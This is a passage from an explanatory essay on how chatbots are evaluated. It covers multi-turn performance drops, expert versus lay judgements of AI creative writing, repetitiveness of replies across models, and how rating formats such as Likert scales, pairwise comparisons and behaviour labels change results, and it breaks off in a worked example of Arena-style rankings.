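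Models that handled a complete request well often failed when they had to combine several turns, which supports asking raters about coherence across a dialogue. But this doesn't show that the question would have helped rank the models of 2025, because strong and weak models had similar drops in performance, mostly between 30% and 40%.

Follow-up work in 2026 suggests that the weakness persists but is less uniform. In February, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models. The drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In September, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested models that look up documents before answering. Most still did worse when a question came in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.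 Some of the others did worse as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues, which is a different problem from losing track over several turns.

Results on real patients' questions support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), an LLM judge scored GPT-5's first answers at 75.2 out of 100 on average and its answers to the next question at 59.0. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so the gap between the two models was about twice as large on the first turn as on the second. However, follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of a longer conversation.

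Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the ability but misread what the user wants, and their method for correcting the misreading significantly reduced the drop. If they are right, users should spot the failure more easily than outside raters, who might misread the request as the model did.

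None of these experiments asked people to rate coherence. Laban and colleagues scored whether the task succeeded. Their simulated users always supplied every necessary fact by the end, and the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. They also chose tasks with established ways of scoring the answer, so their results don't show whether a chatbot gets lost in the same way when helping someone write a story.

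## How creativity is judged

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is both original and effective for its purpose. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* describes this definition as fairly widely accepted. As an opening line to a neighbour, ten random words would be original but useless, while asking to borrow a cup of sugar would work well enough but the neighbour has heard it before.

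Judging value and judging novelty require different comparisons. Value depends on the task. The joke about managing the neighbour's expectations is good if it makes this neighbour laugh, but it would be terrible at a funeral. Novelty depends on what else exists, so a rater has to compare the joke with other jokes. According to the psychology text *Thinking and Intelligence*, an original idea must have a low probability, which nobody can estimate from a single joke.

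Simonton (2015) argues that the word "novelty" conflates originality with surprise, and proposes making them separate requirements for creativity. The difference matters for chatbots because a joke can surprise the user who asked for it even if the chatbot has already told it to many others.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) judged the creativity of short stories with 14 yes-or-no questions. They based the questions on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which measure how people think, for instance by asking for unusual uses of an object. The tests cover fluency (how many ideas a person has), flexibility (how many kinds of idea), originality, and elaboration (how much detail).

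Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 ways to look for these qualities in fiction, and the researchers grouped the proposals into 14 tests. These include whether the ending feels earned, whether the plot's turns are both surprising and appropriate, whether the story avoids clichés, and whether its world is believable to the senses.

Some of the old names changed meaning. "Fluency", which had referred to the number of ideas, became a heading for pacing, coherence, good endings and skilful metaphors. Only three of the 14 tests come under originality, so a story's total reflects craft more than novelty.

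The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 a one-sentence summary of each plot. The models wrote 36 stories from these summaries and expanded each until it was within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts, including university teachers, literary agents and trained writers, read the stories without the authors' names. Three experts judged each story, which produced 2,016 answers, each with a written reason.

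| Share of answers that were "yes" | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Ending feels earned | 91.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Free of clichés | 91.7% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 2.8% |
| More than one level of meaning | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Original form | 63.9% | 0% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

The experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 32 of 36 comparisons. They agreed only moderately on individual tests but more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69), so the total is more reliable than the result of any one test.

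The same three models then answered the 14 questions as LLM judges. Their average agreement with the experts' majority verdict was between −0.01 and 0.04, about what chance would give. GPT-4 did best on clichés, at 0.31.

The comparison was hard for the models because *The New Yorker* prints a tiny fraction of the fiction that people write, and the study included no stories by amateurs. The experts also recognised most of the GPT stories as AI writing. This could have lowered the stories' marks, although the reasons the experts gave were mostly about the writing, such as meaningless metaphors, characters who appeared and vanished, and overlong endings. The test was easier in one respect, because the models were given the plots of the human stories.

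Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that the tests reflect the taste of a small panel with a background in "highbrow" fiction. A skilful story in a strict traditional form would lose a mark for its unoriginal form. The results are also out of date as a record of what models can do.

### Imitating famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same 20 samples of the author's work and the same descriptions of the author's style and the passage's content.

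In a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each author's works, leaving out the original passage that everyone was imitating. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts.

The raters were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. None of them knew which passages came from AI. Raters compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for 10,920 judgements in all.

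| | Odds ratio | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Better written, prompting only** | | |
| Experts | 0.13 | about 27% |
| General readers | 1.82 | about 57% |
| **Better written, after fine-tuning** | | |
| Experts | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | 5.42 | 70% |
| **Closer in style, prompting only** | | |
| Experts | 0.16 | about 29% |
| General readers | 1.06 | about 51% |
| **Closer in style, after fine-tuning** | | |
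| Experts | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. If raters choose the AI passage a share p of the time, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the human passage's odds are (1 − p) ÷ p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

Odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

If p is 0.58, the odds are 1.38, and their square is about 1.9. An odds ratio of 16.65 therefore means that four in five readers chose the AI passage, not sixteen in seventeen. The paper reports the shares after fine-tuning, and the figures marked "about" are calculated with this formula.

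When the AI was only prompted, experts chose the human passage nearly three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI passage. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passage, general readers by a wider margin.

One explanation is that fine-tuning removed writing habits that experts had learned to dislike. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts tended to reject those that scored as most machine-like, while general readers mostly didn't mind them. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and experts' choices, and all three measured style features together accounted for about 25%, which leaves most of the experts' dislike unexplained.

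The study is strong evidence about the quality of short passages but much weaker evidence about creativity as a whole. The instructions fixed the content, and the goal was to sound like an existing writer. The researchers reply that choosing words, syntax and voice still takes originality. That is a fair point about sentences, but the contest left little room for new ideas, and 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can build a plot.

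Later results also suggest that the wide gap of 2023 has closed for many readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times* in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity and found them largely indistinguishable. The only two significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the AI. An LLM judge favoured the AI stories far more than the human raters did, and its scores differed significantly from theirs on all 11 aspects. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports research from Cambridge University Press that found similar confusion among readers.

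Literary prize results are harder to interpret. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists the results of Japan's 2026 Hoshi award, whose organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. But one apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, and another extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT, so their wins are weak evidence of how well a model writes alone.

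Experts may be harder to impress, but the 27% in the table is for models from 2024 and could easily be out of date.

### Experts or general readers

One argument for using expert judges is that they can explain what they are judging. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the reasons that the same 28 experts and 131 general readers wrote in an earlier sample of the imitation contest. General readers mostly rewarded writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and pointed to particular images, the narrator's voice, or a character's motives. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences.

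Experts also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. In the larger study, experts' agreement on which passage was better written was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. *Art or Artifice?* used the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research that treats the collective judgement of experts in a field as the most valid measure of creative work in it.

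Experts may agree partly because they had similar training. The 28 experts here all lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35, and nearly all had studied or were studying in similar programmes. A different school of writers might agree just as closely on the opposite verdict. General readers can disagree because they like different things. Their individual choices were hard to predict, but the overall preference among the 516 readers was clear.

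The experts were also less sure of their standards than their agreement suggests. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing which passages came from AI. One realised they had chosen "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Several said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good human writing from AI writing.

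The main argument for using general readers as judges is that most writing is for them. If the question is whether a bedtime story or a wedding toast pleases its audience, that audience should judge it, and an expert's criticism of the metaphors is irrelevant. The user who made the request is usually the best judge of the value of a chatbot's response.

Judgments of novelty depend on how much the rater has read. People who have read very little will find almost everything new, even clichés. Experts are better at spotting clichés because they have more to compare a text with. If one group judges both novelty and other aspects of creativity, something is lost whichever group is chosen.

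Even experts recognise repeated phrases only after reading many stories. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts read several batches of four stories each, and some began to notice phrases that recurred across stories, such as "tendrils" and "inky darkness". Each phrase might have looked fine in a single story, and a user chatting with one model rarely reads many stories in a row.

### Ten users and one joke

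Suppose ten people who have just moved house each ask a chatbot for a funny opening line for meeting a neighbour. Eight receive the same joke about managing expectations, word for word, and the other two receive two different jokes. Each person rates their reply from 1 to 5, and the average is 4.6. The chatbot looks very funny by this measure, but the average doesn't reflect how often it repeated itself.

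Each rater saw one joke and liked it. The average would also have been 4.6 if the chatbot had written ten different jokes that people liked equally, so rating single replies more carefully would not reveal the repetition.

A simple diversity score is the share of all possible pairs of replies that are different. Ten replies make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. The eight identical jokes make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 identical pairs, leaving 17 different ones:

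Diversity = 17 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.38

Ten different jokes would score 1, and ten identical ones would score 0.

Another measure is the effective number of jokes, which is how many equally common jokes would give the same variety. It comes from the shares of each joke, here 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

Effective number = exp(−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1)) ≈ 1.9

The chatbot told three jokes, but one was so common that the variety was slightly less than that of two jokes told equally often.

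Neither score measures quality. Ten different jokes would get a perfect diversity score even if nobody found them funny, so an evaluator needs the ratings as well. Replies are rarely identical word for word, so someone has to decide whether two differently worded versions of a joke count as the same joke.

How much the repetition matters depends on who else gets the same joke. The woman moving to a small town has no reason to mind if a stranger three hundred miles away uses hers, but she has good reason to mind if her neighbour asked the same chatbot for a funny way to greet newcomers and got the same joke.

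### How alike the models' replies are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of repetition. In their main comparison, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers turned every reply into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the settings allowed a good deal of randomness.

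Switching to another model didn't add much variety. Replies from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models, made by the same company, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

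The researchers collected 25 human judgements on each item, 31,250 in all: 18,750 ratings of single replies and 12,500 pairwise comparisons. Most studies collect only a few judgements per item, which is too few to distinguish a reply that everybody finds decent from one that half the raters love and half dislike. With 25, the researchers could see how much people disagreed about each item. They found that LLM judges followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed, or where replies were about equally good. The second result is partly to be expected, because any judge's scores will correlate less with human ratings when the replies hardly differ in quality.

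As with the ten jokes, these ratings can't measure the repetition. Adding raters improves the estimate of how much people like a reply, but measuring novelty requires more replies.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the size of the effect. They object that the original paper compared replies to one request with replies to unrelated requests, whose similarity is only about 0.11. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike by that standard. A fairer comparison uses answers to one question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8.

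That weakens the original claim but doesn't refute it. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity comes from the ideas themselves.

The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is partly wrong, and the replies were in one way less varied than it suggested. When the models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 replies that Jiang's team shared. The river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. In 750 replies from 15 newer models, the river still appeared in 80.5%. Among the newer replies that used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, almost the same as in the joke example. But time was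 one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it exaggerates how repetitive models are in general.

Users can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be labelled. But far more replies were too hard to label, and the effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly. The researchers also didn't test whether the stranger metaphors were any good.

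The biggest gap in the evidence is the missing comparison with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose a river almost as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but they didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

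## Rating scales, side-by-side choices and turn-by-turn labels

A rater comparing weekend plans from two chatbots can score each plan, choose the better one, or mark what is wrong with each. The format can change which chatbot wins even if the raters' opinions stay the same. Chatbot researchers mostly use four formats: a Likert rating of the whole dialogue, a Likert rating of every turn, a pairwise comparison, and yes-or-no labels for particular behaviours in every turn.

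Two versions of the woman's conversation about her move could show how they differ. The chatbot writes ten turns in each. The first nine are good and identical in both versions, and the last is Reply A in one and Reply B in the other.

### A score for the whole dialogue

The rater can give the conversation one score for overall quality or separate scores for qualities such as relevance and consistency. A chatbot's result is its average score across dialogues.

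Rating each dialogue on its own is quick, but the score depends on how strict the rater is. Suppose a lenient rater would give the dialogue with Reply A a 3 and the one with Reply B a 4, while a strict rater would give them a 2 and a 3. Both raters prefer Reply B by one point. But if the lenient rater reads only the dialogue with Reply A and the strict rater reads only the one with Reply B, both dialogues get a 3.

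A single score also doesn't show where a conversation went wrong, and it may give too much weight to the last few turns. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had raters judge each of a chatbot's six turns while chatting and then score the whole conversation. Judgements of later turns tended to predict the final score better than judgements of earlier ones. The steakhouse might therefore lower the score more in the chatbot's tenth turn than in its second.

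### A score for every turn

In turn-by-turn rating, the rater scores each of the chatbot's turns from 1 to 5. The dialogue's score is the average over its turns, and the chatbot's score is the average over all turns in all dialogues.

Turn-by-turn labels let a researcher find the bad turn, but averaging them nearly hides it. If a rater gives Reply A a 2 for consistency and each of the nine replies before it a 5, the dialogue scores (9 × 5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 4.7. A ten-reply dialogue with three 4s and seven 5s would also score 4.7. Most users would much prefer the three small flaws to one reply that sends a vegetarian to a steakhouse.

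### A choice between two

A set of pairwise comparisons gives the share that each chatbot wins, plus a share of ties if the researcher allows them. A rater's strictness matters less than it does on a rating scale, because a lenient rater and a strict one can still choose the same reply.

They would do so only if they noticed the steakhouse. A hurried rater might choose Reply A, whose headings and bullet points look especially neat next to a plain paragraph. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style for LLM judges, and people may well have the same weakness.

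A win also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people both scored and compared the same replies, and their scores sometimes conflicted with their choices. They explained their choices by describing differences, such as one reply being "a bit unnatural", but explained their scores mostly by describing what was good about each reply. A rater could give both weekend plans a 4 and still clearly prefer one.

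Some researchers ask raters how strong their preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Raters later repeated 75 of the comparisons. They chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first said "much better", but only 59% if they had said "slightly better". The researchers then tested models on the "much better" pairs alone. This makes the data cleaner but leaves out close calls, which are probably the most common kind of comparison between two good chatbots.

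Ties cause a similar difficulty. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two outside raters judged which system the user would find more satisfying in each of 175 pairs of dialogues. They answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings. The two raters agreed 47% of the time when ties were counted and 65% of the time when they were excluded. Forcing a choice would have produced more wins to count, but some of them would have been little better than guesses.

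### Yes-or-no labels

With behaviour labels, the rater answers a factual-sounding question about every turn of the dialogue, such as whether the chatbot ignored what the user had just said. The result is the share of turns in which the behaviour occurred. "It ignored the user in 10% of its turns" is much easier to interpret than "it scored 3.6 for relevance", and a developer can see from it what to fix.

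Reply A would get a label for contradicting or forgetting something the user said. Reply B would get one for a factual error, if the rater looked up the market's opening time. Each chatbot would then have one fault in ten turns, so adding up faults would produce a tie, as Meena's yes-or-no questions could also do. The joke about the neighbours would not affect the results unless the researcher included a label for humour.

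A label, like a question about fluency, can't be used to rank chatbots if nearly every reply passes. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tried several formats in pilot studies before collecting judgements on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Raters had trouble ranking two replies that both made sense, so the researchers made reasonableness a yes-or-no question. They used a five-point scale for whether a reply's content matched what a human writer had said, but a three-point scale for style, because raters found five points confusing. The models' scores differed for content and style but were nearly the same for reasonableness.

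Labels also don't stop a general impression from swaying raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters checked replies for specific kinds of error, and the researchers had paired some of the replies with the wrong request. The raters rightly marked these mismatched replies as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though those errors don't depend on the request.

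High agreement on labels can also be misleading when a fault is rare, because two people who always answer "no" without reading will still agree. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues found that raters agreed on over 89% of their yes-or-no labels on average, with over 95% agreement on unsafe or non-factual replies and just over 74% on repetitiveness.

### The ABC-Eval study

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) tested all four formats on the same conversations. The paper introduced the behaviour-label method, ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation).

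Forty-six undergraduates talked to four leading chatbots of the time: Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. The students could talk about anything they liked, and each conversation lasted at least 30 turns. The study collected 400 dialogues, 100 for each chatbot. The students scored every dialogue from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and after every two dialogues they also chose the better one on each quality.

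Raters from a data-labelling company then judged the dialogues in 40 ways. Of these, 24 came from assessing eight qualities in three formats (Likert per dialogue, Likert per turn and pairwise comparison). The qualities were consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammar, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality.

The other 16 were behaviour labels. Ten were for faults. A turn could be uninterpretable, antisocial, irrelevant or repetitive. It could also ignore the user, lack empathy, or contradict common sense, known facts, what the chatbot had said earlier or what the user had said. The remaining six were for showing empathy, using facts correctly, following up on the user's last turn, changing the topic, sharing the chatbot's supposed preferences, and sharing its supposed life experiences.

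In the first pilot, raters handled four to nine labels at once, and their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then split the labels into eight tasks of one to four labels each. Agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50 among graduate-level raters, for whom the pilots are easiest to compare. For each task, the researchers also wrote three practice conversations and explained every mistake a rater made on them. Only raters who got at most one or two turns wrong in the last conversation could continue.

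To measure agreement, the researchers had a second person judge each of 100 dialogues from the main study. Raters agreed more closely on most of the behaviour labels than on most Likert ratings or comparisons. Likert ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable, although raters agreed more on which dialogue was better overall than on an overall score. But the paper describes training and screening only for the behaviour labels, so some of their advantage may come from that preparation.

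The researchers also tested how well each judgement predicted the students' own verdicts on quality, to see which judgements mattered to users. Using the students' verdicts instead of the outside raters' was a sensible precaution against the halo effect.

Empathy, relevance and consistency were all substantially related to quality, and errors of common sense were among its strongest predictors. Displays of knowledge predicted quality poorly. In these groups, the behaviour labels generally predicted quality better than the matching Likert ratings, and comparisons predicted it worst. The students were making conversation and didn't need any facts, so the result for knowledge may not apply to uses where people do need them, such as finding out when the market opens.

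Likert ratings of whole dialogues also overlapped heavily. Given a few of a dialogue's scores, the others added little information about its quality. Behaviour labels and turn ratings overlapped less.

Finally, Finch and colleagues counted how many differences between chatbots each judgement could detect. Four chatbots make six pairs, so the maximum is six. The table shows the average of the paper's counts at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

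| Format | Average differences found, out of 6 | Found by overall quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no behaviour labels | 3.31 | not asked |
| Likert per turn | 3.25 | 4 |
| Likert per dialogue | 2.25 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison of dialogues | 0.75 | 1 |

The behaviour labels varied widely in how well they distinguished the chatbots. The label for contradicting the user separated only one of the six pairs. The label for factual errors separated all six but was a poor guide to what the students liked, so a label can be very good at telling chatbots apart on something users hardly notice.

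Finch and colleagues still recommend a Likert rating of the whole dialogue for measuring overall quality, partly because it is cheap, and they add behaviour labels to diagnose specific strengths and weaknesses. That seems reasonable, but the details could easily change with other chatbots. They tested only four, and they chose their final labels using the same data on which those labels had performed well.

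### Why the comparisons found so few differences

Three years earlier, Li, Weston and Roller (2019), researchers at Facebook, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about comparisons. *ACUTE-EVAL* argued that Likert ratings suffer because some raters are stricter than others, and that they often miss real differences between chatbots. In its method, a rater sees two whole dialogues side by side, judges only one speaker in each, and cannot choose a tie.

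They also tested the wording of the question. About 20 people judged one hand-picked pair of dialogues in which one speaker was clearly better. When asked which speaker was more interesting if one had to be interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the same answer. When asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?", only 69.6% did. With so few people, the gap amounts to three or four raters, but such a test is easy to run and few studies include one.

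The comparisons often showed more significant differences between chatbots than Likert ratings from earlier papers had. For chatbots that discussed topics from Wikipedia, comparisons showed eight significant differences and Likert ratings showed six. But for engagingness in a set of small-talk chatbots, Likert ratings showed five of nine differences, while comparisons of the chatbots' conversations with people showed three.

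Comparisons found all nine when each chatbot talked to itself rather than to people. This saves the cost of recruiting people to chat, but it can be unfair to individual chatbots. One that ranked in the middle when it talked to people repeated itself endlessly when it talked to itself, and lost to all the others.

The sample size probably explains most of the conflict with ABC-Eval. Finch and colleagues had only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, so they cut the other formats to 32 dialogues per chatbot to keep the test fair. Every format then used 64 dialogues to compare two chatbots, but those dialogues produced 64 scores for the Likert test and only 32 wins, losses and ties for the comparison test.

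With 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot must win at least 23, or 72%, for the difference to be significant. When Li and colleagues compared seven small-talk chatbots and humans on engagingness, the highest win rate was 71%, so they would have found no significant differences with only 32 comparisons per pair.

Turning scores into wins also discards information. Suppose one chatbot's dialogues are better than another's by half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. If the scores follow a normal curve, the better chatbot wins a random comparison with probability:

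p = Φ(0.5 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.64

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. A standard test on 32 scores per chatbot would detect the difference about half the time, compared with about 22% of the time for a test on 32 wins and losses.

This calculation assumes that raters are as noisy when they compare two dialogues as when they score them separately. The main argument for comparisons is that they are less noisy, because each rater applies one standard to both dialogues. That helps most when different people judge different chatbots, or when raters' standards drift between studies. Finch and colleagues assigned dialogues at random to one pool of raters, so differences in strictness between raters affected all four chatbots about equally, and comparisons had less of this error to correct.

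Comparisons can also yield many more verdicts from the same conversations, since a hundred dialogues from each of two chatbots make 10,000 possible pairs. Smith and colleagues averaged 324 comparisons of whole dialogues per test, enough for a win rate of about 56% to be significant. However, verdicts that share a dialogue aren't fully independent, so they add less information than the same number of independent verdicts would.

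ABC-Eval's comparisons also predicted the students' verdicts worst, which sample size doesn't explain. Workload may be one reason, since its raters had to remember about 60 turns and compare them on eight qualities, whereas Li and colleagues' raters answered one carefully chosen question about shorter dialogues.

### Different formats for different chatbots

Smith's team, which included two of the three researchers behind ACUTE-Eval, later found that no format was best in every case. They compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller model, and one with no fine-tuning on dialogue.

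The study tested comparisons and single-chatbot ratings, each by turn and by dialogue. In turn-by-turn comparisons, the rater chatted live and chose between two possible replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In single-chatbot ratings, the rater marked whether each turn was engaging and gave a score from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot won when raters were asked about preference or engagingness.

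| Full BlenderBot against | Choice every turn | Choice between dialogues | Yes-or-no every turn | Likert at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

In the turn-by-turn columns, a conversation counts as a win if the chatbot did well on enough of its turns, which exaggerates the lead. Against the untrained model, BlenderBot won 82% of turns after the first, which counted as winning 93% of conversations.

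Choosing between replies at every turn worked best when one chatbot was the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is especially obvious to someone who has just written the message before it. But this format is probably worse at catching repetition, because the rival chatbot may have written half of the earlier replies. First turns can also mislead, as people preferred the full BlenderBot to the smaller model in only 26% of them, perhaps because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

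The researchers expected the full BlenderBot to be better and treated a higher win rate as the sign of a better format. That assumption is hard to accept for reply length, because the two versions were the same model and longer replies are easy to spot side by side. The jump from 58% to 77% could mean that comparison reveals a real preference, or that it makes people pay too much attention to length. The same doubt would arise if Reply A won on its layout. Settling this would require separate evidence of which replies served users better.

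They also tried mixing the formats, with one turn-by-turn choice for every five choices between self-chats. The mixture kept some of each format's strengths but didn't beat the best single format in every case.

### Scales without fixed steps

On a five-point scale, a rater who thinks a reply deserves slightly more than a 3 has to round the score. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested whether an open-ended numerical scale works better. Four groups of 40 online raters judged the readability and coherence of chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations.

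One group used a six-point Likert scale and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two used continuous scales. In one, the human reply was worth 100 and raters scored each chatbot reply relative to it, so a reply half as coherent would get 50. In the other, a formula set the value of the human reply.

For coherence, agreement was 0.92 on the scale fixed at 100, 0.81 with the formula, 0.80 for ranking and 0.77 for Likert ratings. Likert ratings trailed by much more on readability, at 0.59 compared with 0.75 or more for the other methods.

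But the continuous scales may have been more reliable and less valid. Readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79 on the scale fixed at 100 and only 0.1 on the Likert scale. A chatbot can write a readable sentence that has nothing to do with the conversation, so the two scores shouldn't always rise and fall together. The researchers suspect that raters relied too heavily on the number they were given. Raters who start from 100 and subtract a similar amount for everything will agree with each other, but their two scores will contain little more information than one.

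### Rating one's own conversation

For any of these formats, researchers must decide whether users or outside readers make the judgments. Earlier tests on role-played dialogues suggested that outside readers can rank chatbots fairly well but are poor at inferring an individual user's experience. Scores from real users also have problems.

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 spoken conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. After each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again. About 44% gave a 5, and ratings in online reviews of products and hotels have a similar distribution. An expert who read 50 of the conversations rated 5 gave 27 of them a 4 or lower.

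Two researchers then judged which dialogue in each of about 400 pairs would make a user more likely to return. Their choices conflicted with the customers' scores in roughly a third of the pairs. The conflict rate was 45%, close to chance, when the customers' scores differed by one point, but only 16% when one customer gave a 1 and the other a 5. Small differences between users' scores are therefore weak evidence about which conversation was better.

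Liang and colleagues treat the experts' choices as more accurate. The two experts agreed closely with each other, but only the customers knew whether they wanted to talk to Gunrock again. A customer who enjoyed a clumsy chat about a favourite film isn't wrong to give it a 5. The experts are probably better than the customers at finding faults to repair, but worse at judging whether the customers had a good time.

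Researchers can collect judgements from both users and outside raters instead of choosing between them. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), users rated their own dialogues, and three outside raters then judged the same dialogues as if they had been the users.

More recent evidence suggests that the format affects how well an outsider can stand in for the user. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with language models on personal and everyday topics. They answered yes-or-no questions about each turn, including what they would have preferred the model to do. They also chose between different versions of each reply and rated each whole conversation.

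Three outsiders later tried to predict the participants' answers in seven of the conversations. They got between 74% and 81% of the yes-or-no preferences right, but only 50% to 72% of the choices between two replies, where random guessing would get half right. The pilot was tiny, and some yes-or-no answers may have been easy to guess. But it suggests that a reader can often tell that a user wanted sympathy rather than advice without knowing which of two sympathetic replies the user would choose.

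The researchers also tested how well 11 language models could predict the answers, and the ranking depended heavily on the format. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting choices between replies but worst at predicting yes-or-no preferences. Qwen 2.5 72B was worst at predicting the choices but best at predicting ratings of whole conversations. These rankings don't measure how well the models themselves converse. But because the same 11 people gave all the answers about the same 200 conversations, the formats seem to have captured different parts of what they thought.

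## How votes become a ranking

Arena's visitors choose between two replies at a time, but its leaderboard gives every chatbot a single score. The share of votes a chatbot wins would be the simplest score, but it would be unfair because chatbots don't all meet the same opponents equally often, as developers keep adding new models and withdrawing old ones.

### Three chatbots and 535 votes

Suppose visitors compare three chatbots called Ash, Birch and Cedar:

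| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ash against Birch | 100 | 60–40 |
| Ash against Cedar | 35 | 30–5 |
| Birch against Cedar | 400 | 320–80 |

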